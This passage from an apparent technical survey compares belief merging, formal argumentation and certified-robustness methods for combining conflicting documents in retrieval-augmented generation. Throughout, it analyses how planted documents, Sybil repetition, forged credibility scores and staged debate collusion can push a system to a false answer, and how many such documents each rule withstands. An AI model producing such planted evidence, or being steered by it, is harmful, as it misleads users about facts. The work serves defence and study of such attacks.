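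Konieczny and Pino Pérez illustrate the difference with four co-owners of a block of flats who are deciding whether to build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. The integrity constraint is that building two or more of these raises the rent. Two owners want all three and don't care about the rent. The third wants nothing built and no rent increase, and the fourth wants the court and the car park with no increase. With Hamming distance and sum, the group builds everything and the rent rises, because this outcome has the lowest total distance, 5. However, it is 4 away from what the third owner wants. Leximax selects either the court or the car park alone, with no rent increase. The total distance is then 6, but no owner is more than 2 away from the outcome.

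A compromise of this kind makes sense for preferences but can be false for facts. Suppose three documents cover the same three events, and each reports that a different two happened and the third did not. Merging with Hamming distance and sum gives the result that all three happened, because two documents support each event, but no document reports this. With drastic distance, the three documents' versions tie. Konieczny and Pino Pérez similarly argue that when doctors propose different treatments, it is better to choose one than to blend them.

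### What a merging operator should satisfy

Konieczny and Pino Pérez list nine postulates for merging, numbered IC0 to IC8:

- The result satisfies the integrity constraint (IC0) and is consistent if the constraint is (IC1).
- If the sources and the constraint don't conflict, the result is everything they state together (IC2).
- Rewording a source without changing its meaning has no effect (IC3).
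- Merging two bases that both satisfy the constraint doesn't favor either one (IC4).
- If the results for two groups overlap, merging the groups together gives exactly the overlap (IC5 and IC6).
- If a stricter constraint still allows some of the chosen worlds, the operator now chooses exactly those (IC7 and IC8).

Operators that use sum or leximax satisfy all nine, with any distance.

When a profile has only one base, such an operator performs AGM revision, with the integrity constraint as the new information. It therefore accepts the constraint unconditionally, just as the Success postulate requires for new claims. A system should use only facts it is sure of as constraints, never a claim from a retrieved document.

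### Marie's false report

Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, show how a source can manipulate merging. In their example, three friends are planning a holiday and must decide whether it will be long, whether to visit the seaside and whether to visit the mountains. Each would accept certain combinations:

- Marie would accept a short stay at home, a short trip to the mountains, or a long trip to both the mountains and the seaside.
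- Alain would accept a short trip to the mountains or a long one to the seaside.
- Pierre would accept a short stay at home or a long trip to the seaside.

The table gives the Hamming distance from each possible holiday to each friend's base. The last two columns show what happens if Marie omits the long trip to both places from her report.

| Holiday | Marie | Alain | Pierre | Total | Marie's false report | New total |
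|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, at home | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | **1** |
| Short, mountains | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 | **1** |
| Short, seaside | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Short, both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Long, at home | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Long, mountains | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Long, seaside | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 2 | 2 |
| Long, both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If everyone is honest, three holidays tie with a total distance of 1, and one of them is the long seaside trip, which Marie doesn't want. She removes it from the tie by leaving the long trip to both places out of her report, even though she would accept that trip. The trip to both places would not have won anyway, but it differs from the long seaside trip in only one respect, so including it puts the seaside trip 1 away from a holiday she reports. Without it, the seaside trip is 2 away from the nearest holiday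 she reports, and only holidays that Marie accepts remain in the merged base.

The same lie fails under drastic distance. The long seaside trip is at distance 1 from Marie's honest report because she doesn't accept it, and she can't increase that distance by removing anything from her report.

### Which operators are strategy-proof

An operator is strategy-proof if no source can ever get a result it likes better by misreporting its base, even if it knows what everyone else will report. Formally, there must be no case in which:

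i(K, Δ(E + K′)) > i(K, Δ(E + K))

Here K is the source's real base, K′ is a false one, E contains the other sources' bases, Δ is the merging operator, and i measures how satisfied the source is with the result. Everaere and colleagues first study three measures:

- **Weak.** The source is satisfied if it accepts at least one world in the merged base. Marie scores 1 with or without her lie.
- **Strong.** The source is satisfied only if it accepts every world in the merged base. Marie's lie raises her score from 0 to 1.
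- **Probabilistic.** Satisfaction is the share of worlds in the merged base that the source accepts. Marie's lie raises it from 2/3 to 1.

They then add the Dalal measure, which also takes account of near misses. It is higher when fewer facts separate the source's base from the nearest world in the merged base.

| Operator | Strategy-proof under the first three measures? | Under the Dalal measure? |
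|---|---|---|
| Drastic distance, sum or leximax | Yes | No |
| Hamming distance, sum | If the source accepts only one world; under the weak and strong measures, also with two sources and no constraint | No |
| Hamming distance, leximax | Only under the strong measure, with two sources, no constraint and a source that accepts one world | No |

Drastic distance prevents manipulation because a source can affect a world's score only by accepting or rejecting that world. A source that misreports can therefore only help worlds it doesn't want or hurt worlds it does.

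With Hamming distance and leximax, a source can gain by exaggerating, as in haggling. Suppose one source denies three claims, and another wants the system to accept the second and third. If the second source reports its real position, the compromise accepts just one of those two claims. If it asserts all three, every outcome that accepts one or two of the claims ties for best, including the one it wanted.

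Even drastic distance allows tactical voting if a source's satisfaction is judged by the Dalal measure, which counts the facts on which the source's view differs from the nearest merged result. Suppose a source wants a system to believe that a company paid a fine and lost its license. Two other documents deny both claims, and a third supports the fine but denies the license loss. If the source reports both claims, the full denial wins with two supporters, and the source disagrees with the result on both facts. If it reports the same version as the third document, that version ties with the full denial, and the nearest result differs from what the source wants on only one fact.

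This fits the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem that no voting method meeting a few sensible requirements is strategy-proof. The first three measures avoid the problem by dividing worlds only into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A source that also prefers some unacceptable worlds to others has a reason to vote tactically.

In *Impossibility in Belief Merging*, Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez (2016) prove a version of Arrow's theorem, another voting result, for belief merging. It applies to sources that supply more than a set of acceptable worlds, such as a ranking of all worlds by plausibility. Roughly, if sources can hold a wide enough variety of rankings, and the choice between two worlds depends only on how the sources rank those two, then one source is a dictator, meaning that the merged beliefs always imply that source's beliefs. Plain belief bases don't allow enough variety for the theorem to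 apply, so it matters little for documents that each name one answer. A dictator is also not always bad for a retrieval system. For example, an official register that always prevails on who heads an agency would be a dictator, but it would be dangerous only if an attacker could edit it or it went out of date.

### When merging becomes a vote

Everaere and colleagues point out that merging with drastic distance and sum keeps the worlds that satisfy the largest number of bases. The operator thus finds the largest sets of sources that are consistent with each other and with the constraint, and accepts what they support. Drastic distance with leximax gives the same result, since every distance is 0 or 1 and only the number of 1s matters. Some defenses for RAG systems apply the same rule to documents, as a later section explains.

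This is close to approval voting, in which each voter can approve any number of candidates and the candidate with the most approvals wins. If every document names exactly one answer, it becomes plurality voting. In the ten-document example, it gives the same answers as the majority rule.

Being strategy-proof doesn't protect the rule in case 3, where A is right but six planted documents name B. It means that a source that wants the answer B can do no better than to report B, which each planted document already does. The definition also covers only one source changing one report, while the attacker controls six sources. A strategy-proof operator can therefore still have no protection against a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many.

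Giving more weight to documents that commit to fewer answers can improve accuracy when sources are honest. In *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*, Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021) tested this kind of weighting on three sets of image labels. Their theory was that people who know the answer approve fewer options, and their rules beat standard approval voting. But the method assumes that voters are truthful, and an attacker can get extra weight by naming only one answer.

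### How repetition changes the result

Konieczny and Pino Pérez define a class of majority operators by adding one more postulate to the nine. For any two groups of sources E₁ and E₂, there must be a number n such that:

Δ(E₁ + n copies of E₂) implies Δ(E₂)

Under the Majority postulate, any group prevails if its members appear often enough. Every operator based on sum provably satisfies this postulate, whatever distance it uses.

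The postulate is reasonable for a committee, where each copy represents another person. For retrieved documents, it describes how a Sybil attack succeeds. If E₁ is the set of honest documents and E₂ is a planted document, n is the number of copies the attacker needs. In case 3, four honest documents name A and the attacker has six that name B. Under drastic distance and sum, the attacker would need only four to tie and five to win.

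Choosing an operator outside this class doesn't remove the problem, because any operator that satisfies all nine original postulates is affected by repeated documents. Suppose the constraint is that either A or B heads the agency, and one document names each. By IC4, the operator can't favor either document, so the result leaves both answers open. If a second document also names B, IC5 and IC6 require the operator to choose B, because B was one of the answers left open.

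An operator can ignore copies if it doesn't have to satisfy every postulate. One that Konieczny and Pino Pérez review, which fails three of the nine, pools the statements from all the sources, so duplicates disappear. It then finds every consistent set of statements that can't be enlarged without a contradiction, and accepts only what follows from each of these sets. In case 3, it returns "A or B", however many documents name B. But it would return the same result if nine honest documents named A and a single planted one named B. An attacker can therefore no longer choose the answer, but can still stop the system from settling on one by planting a single document.

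A less extreme rule is a two-thirds quota, under which the system accepts an answer only if more than two thirds of the documents support it. It would answer correctly in cases 1 and 2, where the leading answer has seven documents out of ten, and abstain in case 3, where it has six. Replacing one more honest document with a planted one in case 3 would still make the system answer B.

### When a majority finds the truth

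Merging can aim either to represent what the sources believe or to find out what is true. The Condorcet jury theorem is the classic argument that a majority vote can find the truth. Allouche and colleagues state it for independent voters choosing between two answers that are equally likely beforehand. If each voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half, then the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of voters and approaches 1.

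Votes are independent here if, once you know the right answer, learning how one voter voted tells you nothing more about how another did. Formally, the probability of any combination of votes, given the right answer, is the product of the individual probabilities. Copied documents violate this because they are all right or all wrong together. The table shows the effect of copying among nine documents when an honest source is right 70% of the time.

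| Nine documents | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All honest and independent | 90% |
| All copies of one honest document | 70% |
| Six honest and independent, three planted with the wrong answer | 42% |
| Four honest and independent, five planted with the wrong answer | 0% |

*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) describes extensions of the theorem that let voters differ in reliability as long as the average is above one half, and some that allow limited correlation between votes. Documents planted to support a wrong answer have a reliability of zero. If honest documents are right 70% of the time, the average falls below one half once planted documents make up more than 2/7 (about 29%) of the total. If honest documents are always right, the limit is one half. Retrieving more documents helps only if it lowers the planted share, and an attacker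 can respond by planting more.

With more than two possible answers, an attacker may need even fewer documents. *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging*, by Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, describes an extension in which the right answer only has to be more likely than any other answer. Suppose honest documents name the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. The right answer will win a large enough vote because the errors are split among the wrong answers. But if planted documents all name the same wrong answer, it overtakes the right one once they make up more than a sixth of the total.

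The best distance depends on the kind of mistakes honest sources make. *Belief Merging Operators as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* treats each base as a noisy report of the true world and identifies which operator best estimates that world. Drastic distance with sum is best if each source misjudges whole worlds, with the same probability of error for each one. Hamming distance with sum is best if sources get individual facts wrong, as when a page lists the right head of an agency but the wrong address. Neither model of error describes an attacker, who deliberately picks a falsehood and repeats it.

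A system could instead estimate how reliable each source is. In Karge's model, voters practice on a series of questions, learn how often they are right, and vote on the final question only if they are confident enough in their reliability. Karge proves a version of the jury theorem for those who vote and suggests that this method could reduce false answers from groups of language models. But it relies on unreliable voters choosing to abstain, which an attacker has no reason to do.

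Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Who's the Expert?*, have the agent judge its sources' expertise. In their example, a reliable blood test shows that one patient has a condition that Dr. A had said was absent. Dr. A and Dr. B then disagree about whether a second patient has it. The agent can reasonably trust Dr. B, because Dr. A has already been wrong about this condition. Singleton and Booth assume that sources are honest and report falsehoods only when they lack expertise. A dishonest source could build a good record on claims the agent can check, then lie about an important one it can't.

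### Merging claims before a model writes

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, used belief merging to summarize film reviews. They wanted to stop language models from smoothing over disagreements between critics, so they took the job of combining opinions away from the model that writes the summary:

1. A model with 72 billion parameters reads each review and records whether it is positive or negative about aspects of the film such as its plot, script and pacing.
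2. A distance-based operator merges these opinions. If several results tie, it averages them.
3. A language model turns each merged opinion into a sentence, then combines the sentences into a summary.

They compared this with two methods in which the model combines the reviews itself. Fusion-of-N gives the model all the reviews to fuse into one summary, and QA prompting has it answer a set of questions about the reviews first. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on several criteria. The table shows the scores for how well the summaries preserved the contrast between opposing views.

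| Model writing the summary | Fusion-of-N | QA prompting | Belief merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B | 1.18 | 1.95 | 6.42 |
| Llama, 8B | 3.25 | 2.13 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 6.68 | 2.78 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 6.36 | 2.66 | 6.71 |

With belief merging, the results depended far less on which model wrote the summary. The Llama models improved greatly over Fusion-of-N, but the Qwen models barely changed. For GPT-5, adding belief merging to Fusion-of-N lowered the score from 6.66 to 5.35, so a strong model may lose useful detail when it works from merged opinions instead of the reviews.

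Some of the Llama models' improvement probably came from the much larger model that read the reviews for them. Aghaebe and colleagues checked summaries by hand for only 50 films. Their experiment measured how fairly summaries represent opinions, not whether they reach a true answer, and it included no planted reviews.

The design could still limit some attacks on questions of fact. If a system reduces each document to the answer it supports before merging, then confident wording, a claim of official backing or a place at the top of the list can't give that document extra weight during merging. Planted text could still mislead the model that extracts the answers, though. Planting many documents with the same answer would also remain just as effective, because the operator would count each one as a separate source.

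## How does formal argumentation settle conflicting evidence?

Formal argumentation settles conflicts based on which documents contradict which, whereas belief merging mostly depends on how many sources support each answer. It accepts a document only if other accepted documents answer every objection to it, so one good objection can defeat a large group of documents. This helps when the objection is made in good faith, but an attacker can also exploit it by writing objections.

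### Arguments and attacks

Phan Minh Dung introduced the standard theory in 1995. An argumentation framework consists of a finite set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. "Attack" is the theory's technical term for an objection and has nothing to do with planted documents. The theory leaves out the content of the arguments, so a framework is simply a graph with an arrow for each attack. Four definitions matter here:

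- **Conflict-free set.** No argument in the set attacks another argument in it.
- **Defense.** A set defends an argument if it contains a counterattack on every argument that attacks it.
- **Grounded extension.** This is the most cautious set of accepted arguments: those that nothing attacks, plus those they defend, step by step.
- **Stable extension.** This is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

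Suppose a system retrieves three articles. Article 1 names B as head of an agency, article 2 names A, and article 3 is a correction in which the publisher of article 1 withdraws its story. Articles 1 and 2 attack each other, and article 3 attacks article 1. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, describe a labeling procedure that finds the grounded extension:

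1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks. Here that is article 3.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks. That removes article 1.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are all rejected. That adds article 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The grounded extension is articles 2 and 3, so the system answers A. A vote would have tied, with one article for each answer. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, which can be empty, but a framework can have several stable extensions or none.

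### When documents contradict each other mutually

Most retrieved documents don't comment on one another. If two of them give conflicting answers, each is an objection to the other, so the attack is mutual. In *Symmetric Argumentation Frameworks*, Coste-Marquis, Devred and Marquis studied frameworks in which every attack is mutual and no argument attacks itself.

They proved that when every attack is mutual, the grounded extension contains only the arguments that nothing attacks. An unattacked argument attacks nothing in return, so it can't defend any other argument. They also proved that the stable extensions are exactly the conflict-free sets to which no argument can be added without creating a conflict. Defense adds no requirement, because each argument already attacks whatever attacks it.

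In the ten-document example, every document that names A attacks every document that names B, and vice versa. The grounded extension is empty in all three cases, so the system abstains. The system would accept an eleventh document that gave only the agency's address, as long as no other document disputed the address.

There are always two stable extensions, one containing all the documents that name A and one containing all those that name B. Stable semantics gives no reason to prefer either, even if one is larger, whereas the merging rule that picks the largest consistent set would choose the larger one. Coste-Marquis and colleagues also showed that every argument belongs to at least one stable extension, so a system that accepted any document found in some stable extension would accept every document, including a planted one.

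Under the grounded extension, an attacker can't make the system give a planted answer but can easily stop it from giving the answer found in honest documents. If nine honest documents name A and one planted document names B, all ten are contested and the system accepts none of them.

An attacker can do more if the system also recognizes one-way objections, like the correction in the first example. Suppose it treats the sentence "pages that name A are out of date" as a separate argument that attacks every document naming A. If none of those documents discusses its own age, nothing attacks the sentence. The grounded extension then contains the sentence and every document that names B, so a single planted document defeats all seven honest ones in case 1. CorruptRAG, the attack that presents the right answer as outdated, already uses texts of this kind. A recent date on an honest page could counter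 the objection, but only if the system can verify it.

### Letting only the more credible document attack

If a system has a rough estimate of each document's credibility, it can use it to make some mutual attacks one-way. *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (Bienvenu and Bourgaux, 2020) describes the standard method and applies it to databases containing contradictory facts. An attack fails if its target is preferred to the attacker. If neither is preferred, the attack remains mutual. The preferences can come from scoring each fact and preferring the one with the higher score.

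In the ten-document example, suppose the document with the highest score names A and no document that names B has the same score. The grounded extension follows in three steps:

1. Nothing successfully attacks the top document, so the system accepts it.
2. The top document attacks every document that names B, so the system rejects them all.
3. The other documents that name A have no remaining attackers, so the system accepts them too.

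The number of documents on each side does not affect the outcome. In case 3, one honest document with the top score is enough for the system to reach the right answer, whether the attacker plants six documents or six thousand. But in case 1, one planted document with the top score makes the system reject all seven honest documents and accept B.

The accuracy of the scores therefore limits how well the method works. If the scores were random, the average attack success rate would be 40%, the same as for an agent that believes whichever document it reads last. If the attacker can forge a top score, the rate is 100%.

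A system also needs a rule for documents that disagree but are equally credible. Under the standard method, these documents still attack each other, so if all ten had the same score, the system would accept none. Some systems instead drop the attacks between tied documents, and would then accept all ten even though they contradict each other.

The grounded extension can also be more cautious than necessary. Bienvenu and Bourgaux give an abstract example that fits the following situation. Two equally credible registers name A and B as head of an agency. A less credible news story says that C runs it from an office in Berlin, and a still less credible blog says the office is in Bonn. Whichever register is right, the news story is wrong about the head. If the system then rejects the whole story, nothing is left to contradict the blog, and both stable extensions contain it. But the grounded extension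 is empty, because the procedure has to start from an argument that nothing attacks, and every argument here is attacked. However, the grounded extension is quick to compute, while finding everything that all the stable extensions share can be very slow in large databases.

### Adding up support and attack

Dung's theory either accepts an argument or doesn't. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1 and allows arguments to support each other as well as attack. Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *ArgRAG*, use one to check whether a claim is true:

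1. Treat the claim and each retrieved passage as an argument with a base strength of 0.5.
2. Have a language model label each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and drop the irrelevant ones.
3. Give the model all the remaining passages at once and have it list the pairs that support or contradict each other.
4. Compute the final strength of every argument with a fixed formula.
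5. Call the claim true if its strength is at least 0.5, and false otherwise.

If every passage is irrelevant, ArgRAG has the model judge the claim without documents. Otherwise the model only labels the passages, and the formula determines the verdict. A user can inspect the graph, change a base strength or a label, and see how the result changes. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user lowers the base strength of a weak study to 0.1 and raises that of a stronger one to 0.9. The claim's strength falls to 0.46, and the verdict becomes false.

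The formula, called quadratic energy, first computes the balance of the evidence for an argument:

E = total strength of its supporters − total strength of its attackers

It then moves the argument's base strength b up or down:

strength = b + (1 − b) × h(E) − b × h(−E)

Here h(x) is x² / (1 + x²) if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The strength approaches 1 as support grows and 0 as attacks grow.

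In case 1 of the ten-document example, seven documents support the claim "A heads the agency" and three attack it. Without links between the documents, each keeps its strength of 0.5. Then E = 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 and h(2) = 4/5, so the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. In case 3, E = 2 − 3 = −1 and h(1) = 1/2, so the strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The last column of the table adds ArgRAG's links, where each document supports those it agrees with and attacks those it contradicts.

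| Case | Documents naming A and B | E without links | Strength of "A" without links | Strength of "A" with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A is right | 7 and 3 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2. B is right | 3 and 7 | −2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 3. A is right | 4 and 6 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The method gives the same verdicts as the majority rule, so it also fails in case 3. The links make the error worse because the six planted documents strengthen one another and weaken the four genuine ones, so the system would reject the right answer with near certainty. With five documents on each side and no links, the claim's strength is exactly 0.5, and ArgRAG would label both "A heads the agency" and "B heads the agency" true.

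Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026) showed in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* that this agreement with voting is general. They adapted ArgRAG to questions with several possible answers, using equal base strengths and no links between sources. An answer with more votes has more supporters and fewer attackers, so the formula never gives it a lower strength than one with fewer votes, and the adapted method always returns the most common answer.

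Their test on simulated people shows how voting can fail without an attacker. Five sources describe a person's last 30 days: a planner, a daily self-report, a payment log, a device log and a profile. Each has its own bias. In one example, the person cooked 56.5% of their meals at home. The planner recorded intentions, the self-report overstated home cooking, and the payment log missed some meals eaten out, so all three indicated 70% or more. Only the profile indicated the right range, and the device log had nothing on diet. Across all the questions, majority voting was right about 69% of the time. Using the best single source for each question scored 77.3%, and a method that learned how each source's answers relate to the truth scored 80.3%. But that method needs labeled past answers from the same sources, which a system rarely has for pages it finds on the web.

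### What a forged strength can do

A system could set base strengths from credibility scores instead of making them all equal. Forged scores would then affect the result, by an amount that depends on the formula. Suppose honest documents have a base strength of 0.5, there are no links, and an attacker gets the maximum of 1 for each planted document. With quadratic energy, a planted document counts as much as two honest ones. In case 1, E for the claim "A" falls from 2 to 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the claim's strength falls from 0.9 to 0.6, so the system still answers A. The attacker needs four of the ten documents to win, whereas one top-scoring document is enough under the grounded extension.

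DF-QuAD, another widely used formula, gives much less protection. It subtracts each argument's strength from 1, then multiplies the results separately for supporters and attackers. The side with the smaller product wins. Seven honest supporters with a strength of 0.5 each have a product of 0.5⁷, or about 0.008. One planted attacker with a strength of 1 has a product of 0, so it beats all seven. In case 1, three planted documents would win with a strength of just over 0.8 each.

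ArgLLM, an earlier method, uses DF-QuAD but no documents. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a base strength, then DF-QuAD computes a verdict. Planted documents can't affect ArgLLM, but neither can a correction, so in case 2 it would have only the model's outdated knowledge.

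Freedman and colleagues train models to write and score the arguments, and add a third verdict of "uncertain" for claims of middling strength. ArgRAG could also use this third verdict. If a system with no links between documents abstained whenever a claim's strength was between 0.2 and 0.8, it would give the same results in the three cases as the two-thirds quota in belief merging. One more planted document in case 3 would defeat both.

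### What the accuracy tests found

Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on PubHealth, a set of health claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and RAGuard, a set of political claims with evidence from Reddit discussions. With GPT-4.1-mini and ten passages per claim, ArgRAG was right 89.8% of the time on PubHealth and 80.4% on RAGuard. Standard RAG scored 67.0% and 71.6%, worse than the same model without passages (83.8% and 72.5%). Reasoning step by step about the passages didn't help on PubHealth, where the model scored 64.7%.

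A later comparison with a newer model reached nearly the opposite result. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested ArgRAG against plain RAG and a method of their own on three other fact-checking datasets, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their method combines credibility scores with the grounded extension:

1. A model labels each pair of passages as supporting, contradicting or neither, and leaves out pairs it is unsure about.
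2. A second model, Jev, gives each passage a credibility score.
3. When two passages contradict each other, the one with the higher score attacks the other. Ties produce no attack.
4. A program computes the grounded extension.
5. The language model receives all the passages, their scores and a list of the accepted ones, and gives the final answer.

A filtered version uses this method only when the grounded extension excludes at least one passage, and otherwise uses plain RAG. The table gives the accuracy of each method with ten passages. The last row shows how often the grounded extension excluded no passages.

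| | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 78.6% | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| Plain RAG | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| ArgRAG | 68.7% | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| Credibility and grounded extension | 80.3% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| Filtered version | 78.4% | 80.5% | 84.0% |
| Nothing excluded | 73.1% | 81.9% | 93.5% |

ArgRAG did worse than plain RAG on all three datasets. The reason for the reversal is unclear because the two studies used different models and datasets, but newer models may be better at weighing passages without help. Equal base strengths explain little of ArgRAG's deficit on CONFACT, where replacing them with a model's estimates raised its score only to 69.0%. Reducing each passage to a label such as "supports" or "contradicts" may hurt more, because it discards details that a language model could use.

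Their method excludes at least one passage whenever two passages with different scores contradict each other. So when the grounded extension excluded nothing, the labeling model must have found no contradictions, except perhaps between passages with equal scores. This fits Augenstein's caution that conflicts are rare in text retrieved by real searches, although the model may also have missed some.

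The results also give only weak evidence that the argumentation step improves accuracy. On CONFACT, the full method beat plain RAG by 2.1 points, but the filtered version beat it by only 0.2. Most of the gain therefore came from questions on which the grounded extension accepted every passage, which gave the model no reason to prefer one over another. On AVeriTeC, the full method gained nothing over plain RAG, while the filtered version gained 2.5 points, all from questions on which some passage was excluded. The percentages are consistent with about 610 questions in CONFACT and 200 in each of the other sets, so the filtered version's gains over plain RAG amount to roughly one question in CONFACT, five in AVeriTeC and two in the remaining set.

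Han and colleagues also varied what the final model received on CONFACT. Scores alone gave 78.5%, about the same as plain RAG, and the list of accepted passages alone gave 76.7%, slightly worse. The two together did better, at 80.3%.

In one example, the question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's esophagus. A CNET headline described a burn, but the body of the report said that vomiting had caused the tear. Plain RAG answered yes. Jev scored the body at 0.62 and the headline at 0.40, so the body attacked the headline, and the model correctly answered no.

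The same example shows a weakness in the scoring. Both passages came from one publisher, so their scores must have depended at least partly on the text, which an attacker can write. ArgCheck, another 2026 fact-checking method, uses the grounded extension with priorities between sources. Han and colleagues describe it but didn't include it in their comparison. If the system takes these priorities from a list it maintains and verifies who really published each document, an attacker can't raise a planted document's rank by making it sound credible.

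These figures all measure accuracy on ordinary retrieved evidence, not how often an attack would succeed. An attacker could also influence the answer without manipulating the scores. ArgRAG has a model compare all the relevant passages in one prompt, where a planted passage could influence the labels of the others. In Han and colleagues' method, the final model still reads the rejected passages, so a persuasive one could change the answer even after the grounded extension excluded it.

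### Parties that hide, add or invent arguments

Rahwan and Larson modeled argumentation as a game among parties who each want a particular outcome. Each party chooses which of its arguments to submit, and a judge computes the grounded extension. The method is strategy-proof if no party can do better by holding arguments back.

In general it isn't, as Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, show with a chain of four arguments. Their example is abstract, but it could run as follows, with each argument attacking the next:

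1. The official register was updated last week.
2. The official register is two years old.
3. The official register names A as head of the agency.
4. B heads the agency.

One party holds argument 1, that the register is up to date, and argument 4, which it wants the judge to accept. Two other parties hold 2 and 3. If everyone submits everything, the judge accepts 1, rejects 2, accepts 3 and rejects 4. If the first party hides argument 1, nothing attacks 2, so the judge accepts 2, rejects 3 and accepts 4.

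Rahwan and colleagues proved that hiding arguments never helps if no party holds an argument that directly or indirectly attacks the one it wants accepted. An indirect attack is a chain of attacks with an odd number of steps, like the three steps from argument 1 to argument 4. When each document names either A or B, and documents naming different ones attack each other, a chain between two documents naming B always has an even number of steps. The condition then holds, so an attacker gains nothing by holding back a planted document.

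This gives little protection against an attacker who adds false documents, because the theorem concerns hiding real ones. It assumes that an outside verifier can check whether a party has the evidence for an argument, and that the judge removes any party caught inventing one. A retrieval system would need the same kind of check on its documents before it could rely on the result.

Rahwan and Larson proved that an accepted argument remains accepted when someone adds a new argument that doesn't attack it directly or indirectly. Adding many irrelevant documents to a system therefore can't overturn an accepted answer, unless they push the relevant documents out of the search results.

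Similar problems arise when several judges evaluate the same arguments, as when a system asks several models which documents to accept. In *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)*, Awad, Caminada and colleagues (2016) studied three ways to combine such evaluations and found that judges can usually gain by misreporting their views. But under the most cautious method, a judge's strategic lie never leaves the others worse off than that judge's honest report would. This result doesn't establish that the honest report is correct, and a model fooled by a planted document can sincerely report a false view.

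Opponents may also cooperate secretly. Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, studies a game in which two players take turns adding arguments from private sets, and a player who can't restore their preferred outcome loses. In one example, a player deliberately loses by adding an unnecessary argument that attacks their own best reply. Someone who controlled both models in a debate could stage a defeat in the same way.

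Maher proves that forbidding players from adding unnecessary arguments makes collusion harder to disguise. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, finding a disguised losing strategy then takes more computation than playing honestly, at least in the worst case. Even this rule can't prevent all collusion, because a player sometimes has two legitimate moves, one of which loses. The extra computation also matters little for a small set of documents. Ten planted documents have only 1,024 subsets, so an attacker's program could try them all.

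## How many planted documents can an aggregation rule withstand?

Certified robustness is a proof that an answer stays correct whatever an attacker writes, as long as the attacker controls no more than a stated number of the retrieved documents. Tests against known attacks can't establish this, because someone may later write a better attack. Proving it is also very hard for an ordinary RAG system, because all the documents go into one prompt, where a single planted document can change how the model treats the rest.

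A method called isolate-then-aggregate avoids this problem. The model answers the question from each document separately, so a planted document can affect only the answer drawn from it. A fixed procedure then combines the answers, which for multiple-choice questions can be a simple vote. If the attacker controls k′ documents and the leading answer among the other documents is more than k′ votes ahead of the runner-up, nothing the attacker writes can change the winner. In case 1 of the ten-document example, the seven unplanted documents give A a seven-vote lead, which the three planted ones can't overturn.

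### Counting keywords

Votes are harder to count when the model writes free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, solved this by counting keywords. Their system, RobustRAG, works as follows:

1. The model answers from each document alone, or replies "I don't know" if the document doesn't help.
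2. A program discards the "I don't know" replies and extracts the keywords from the others. It counts each keyword once per answer, so repetition within a document has no effect.
3. The program keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers. For short-answer questions, the threshold was one fifth of the remaining answers or three answers, whichever was lower.
4. The model answers the question again from the surviving keywords, without seeing any documents.

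To compute a certificate, the researchers work out every list of keywords that an attacker could produce. Suppose the attacker controls one of ten documents. Of the nine honest answers, eight contain A and one contains C. If all ten documents produce an answer, a keyword needs a count of two to survive:

- A always survives, because the attacker can't lower its count.
- B, the attacker's answer, never survives, because one planted document can raise its count only from zero to one.
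- C survives only if the attacker's document also mentions it.

The only possible lists are "A" and "A, C". The researchers run the model on both and record the worse result. If the model answers A both times, they have proved that no single planted document could have made the system answer wrongly.

With these settings, the proof would fail for two planted documents. If both named B, B would reach the threshold, and the model would receive A and B without their counts. Xiang and colleagues found that raising the threshold improved certified accuracy, but a higher threshold can remove useful keywords.

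The table gives the results for Mistral-7B with ten documents. In the certified column, one of the ten is planted. The multiple-choice test used a simple vote, and the other tests used keywords.

| Task | Result without attack | Certified result |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 81% | 71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 71% | 38% |
| Natural Questions | 61% | 26% |
| Biographies, scored out of 100 | 64.8 | 46.6 |

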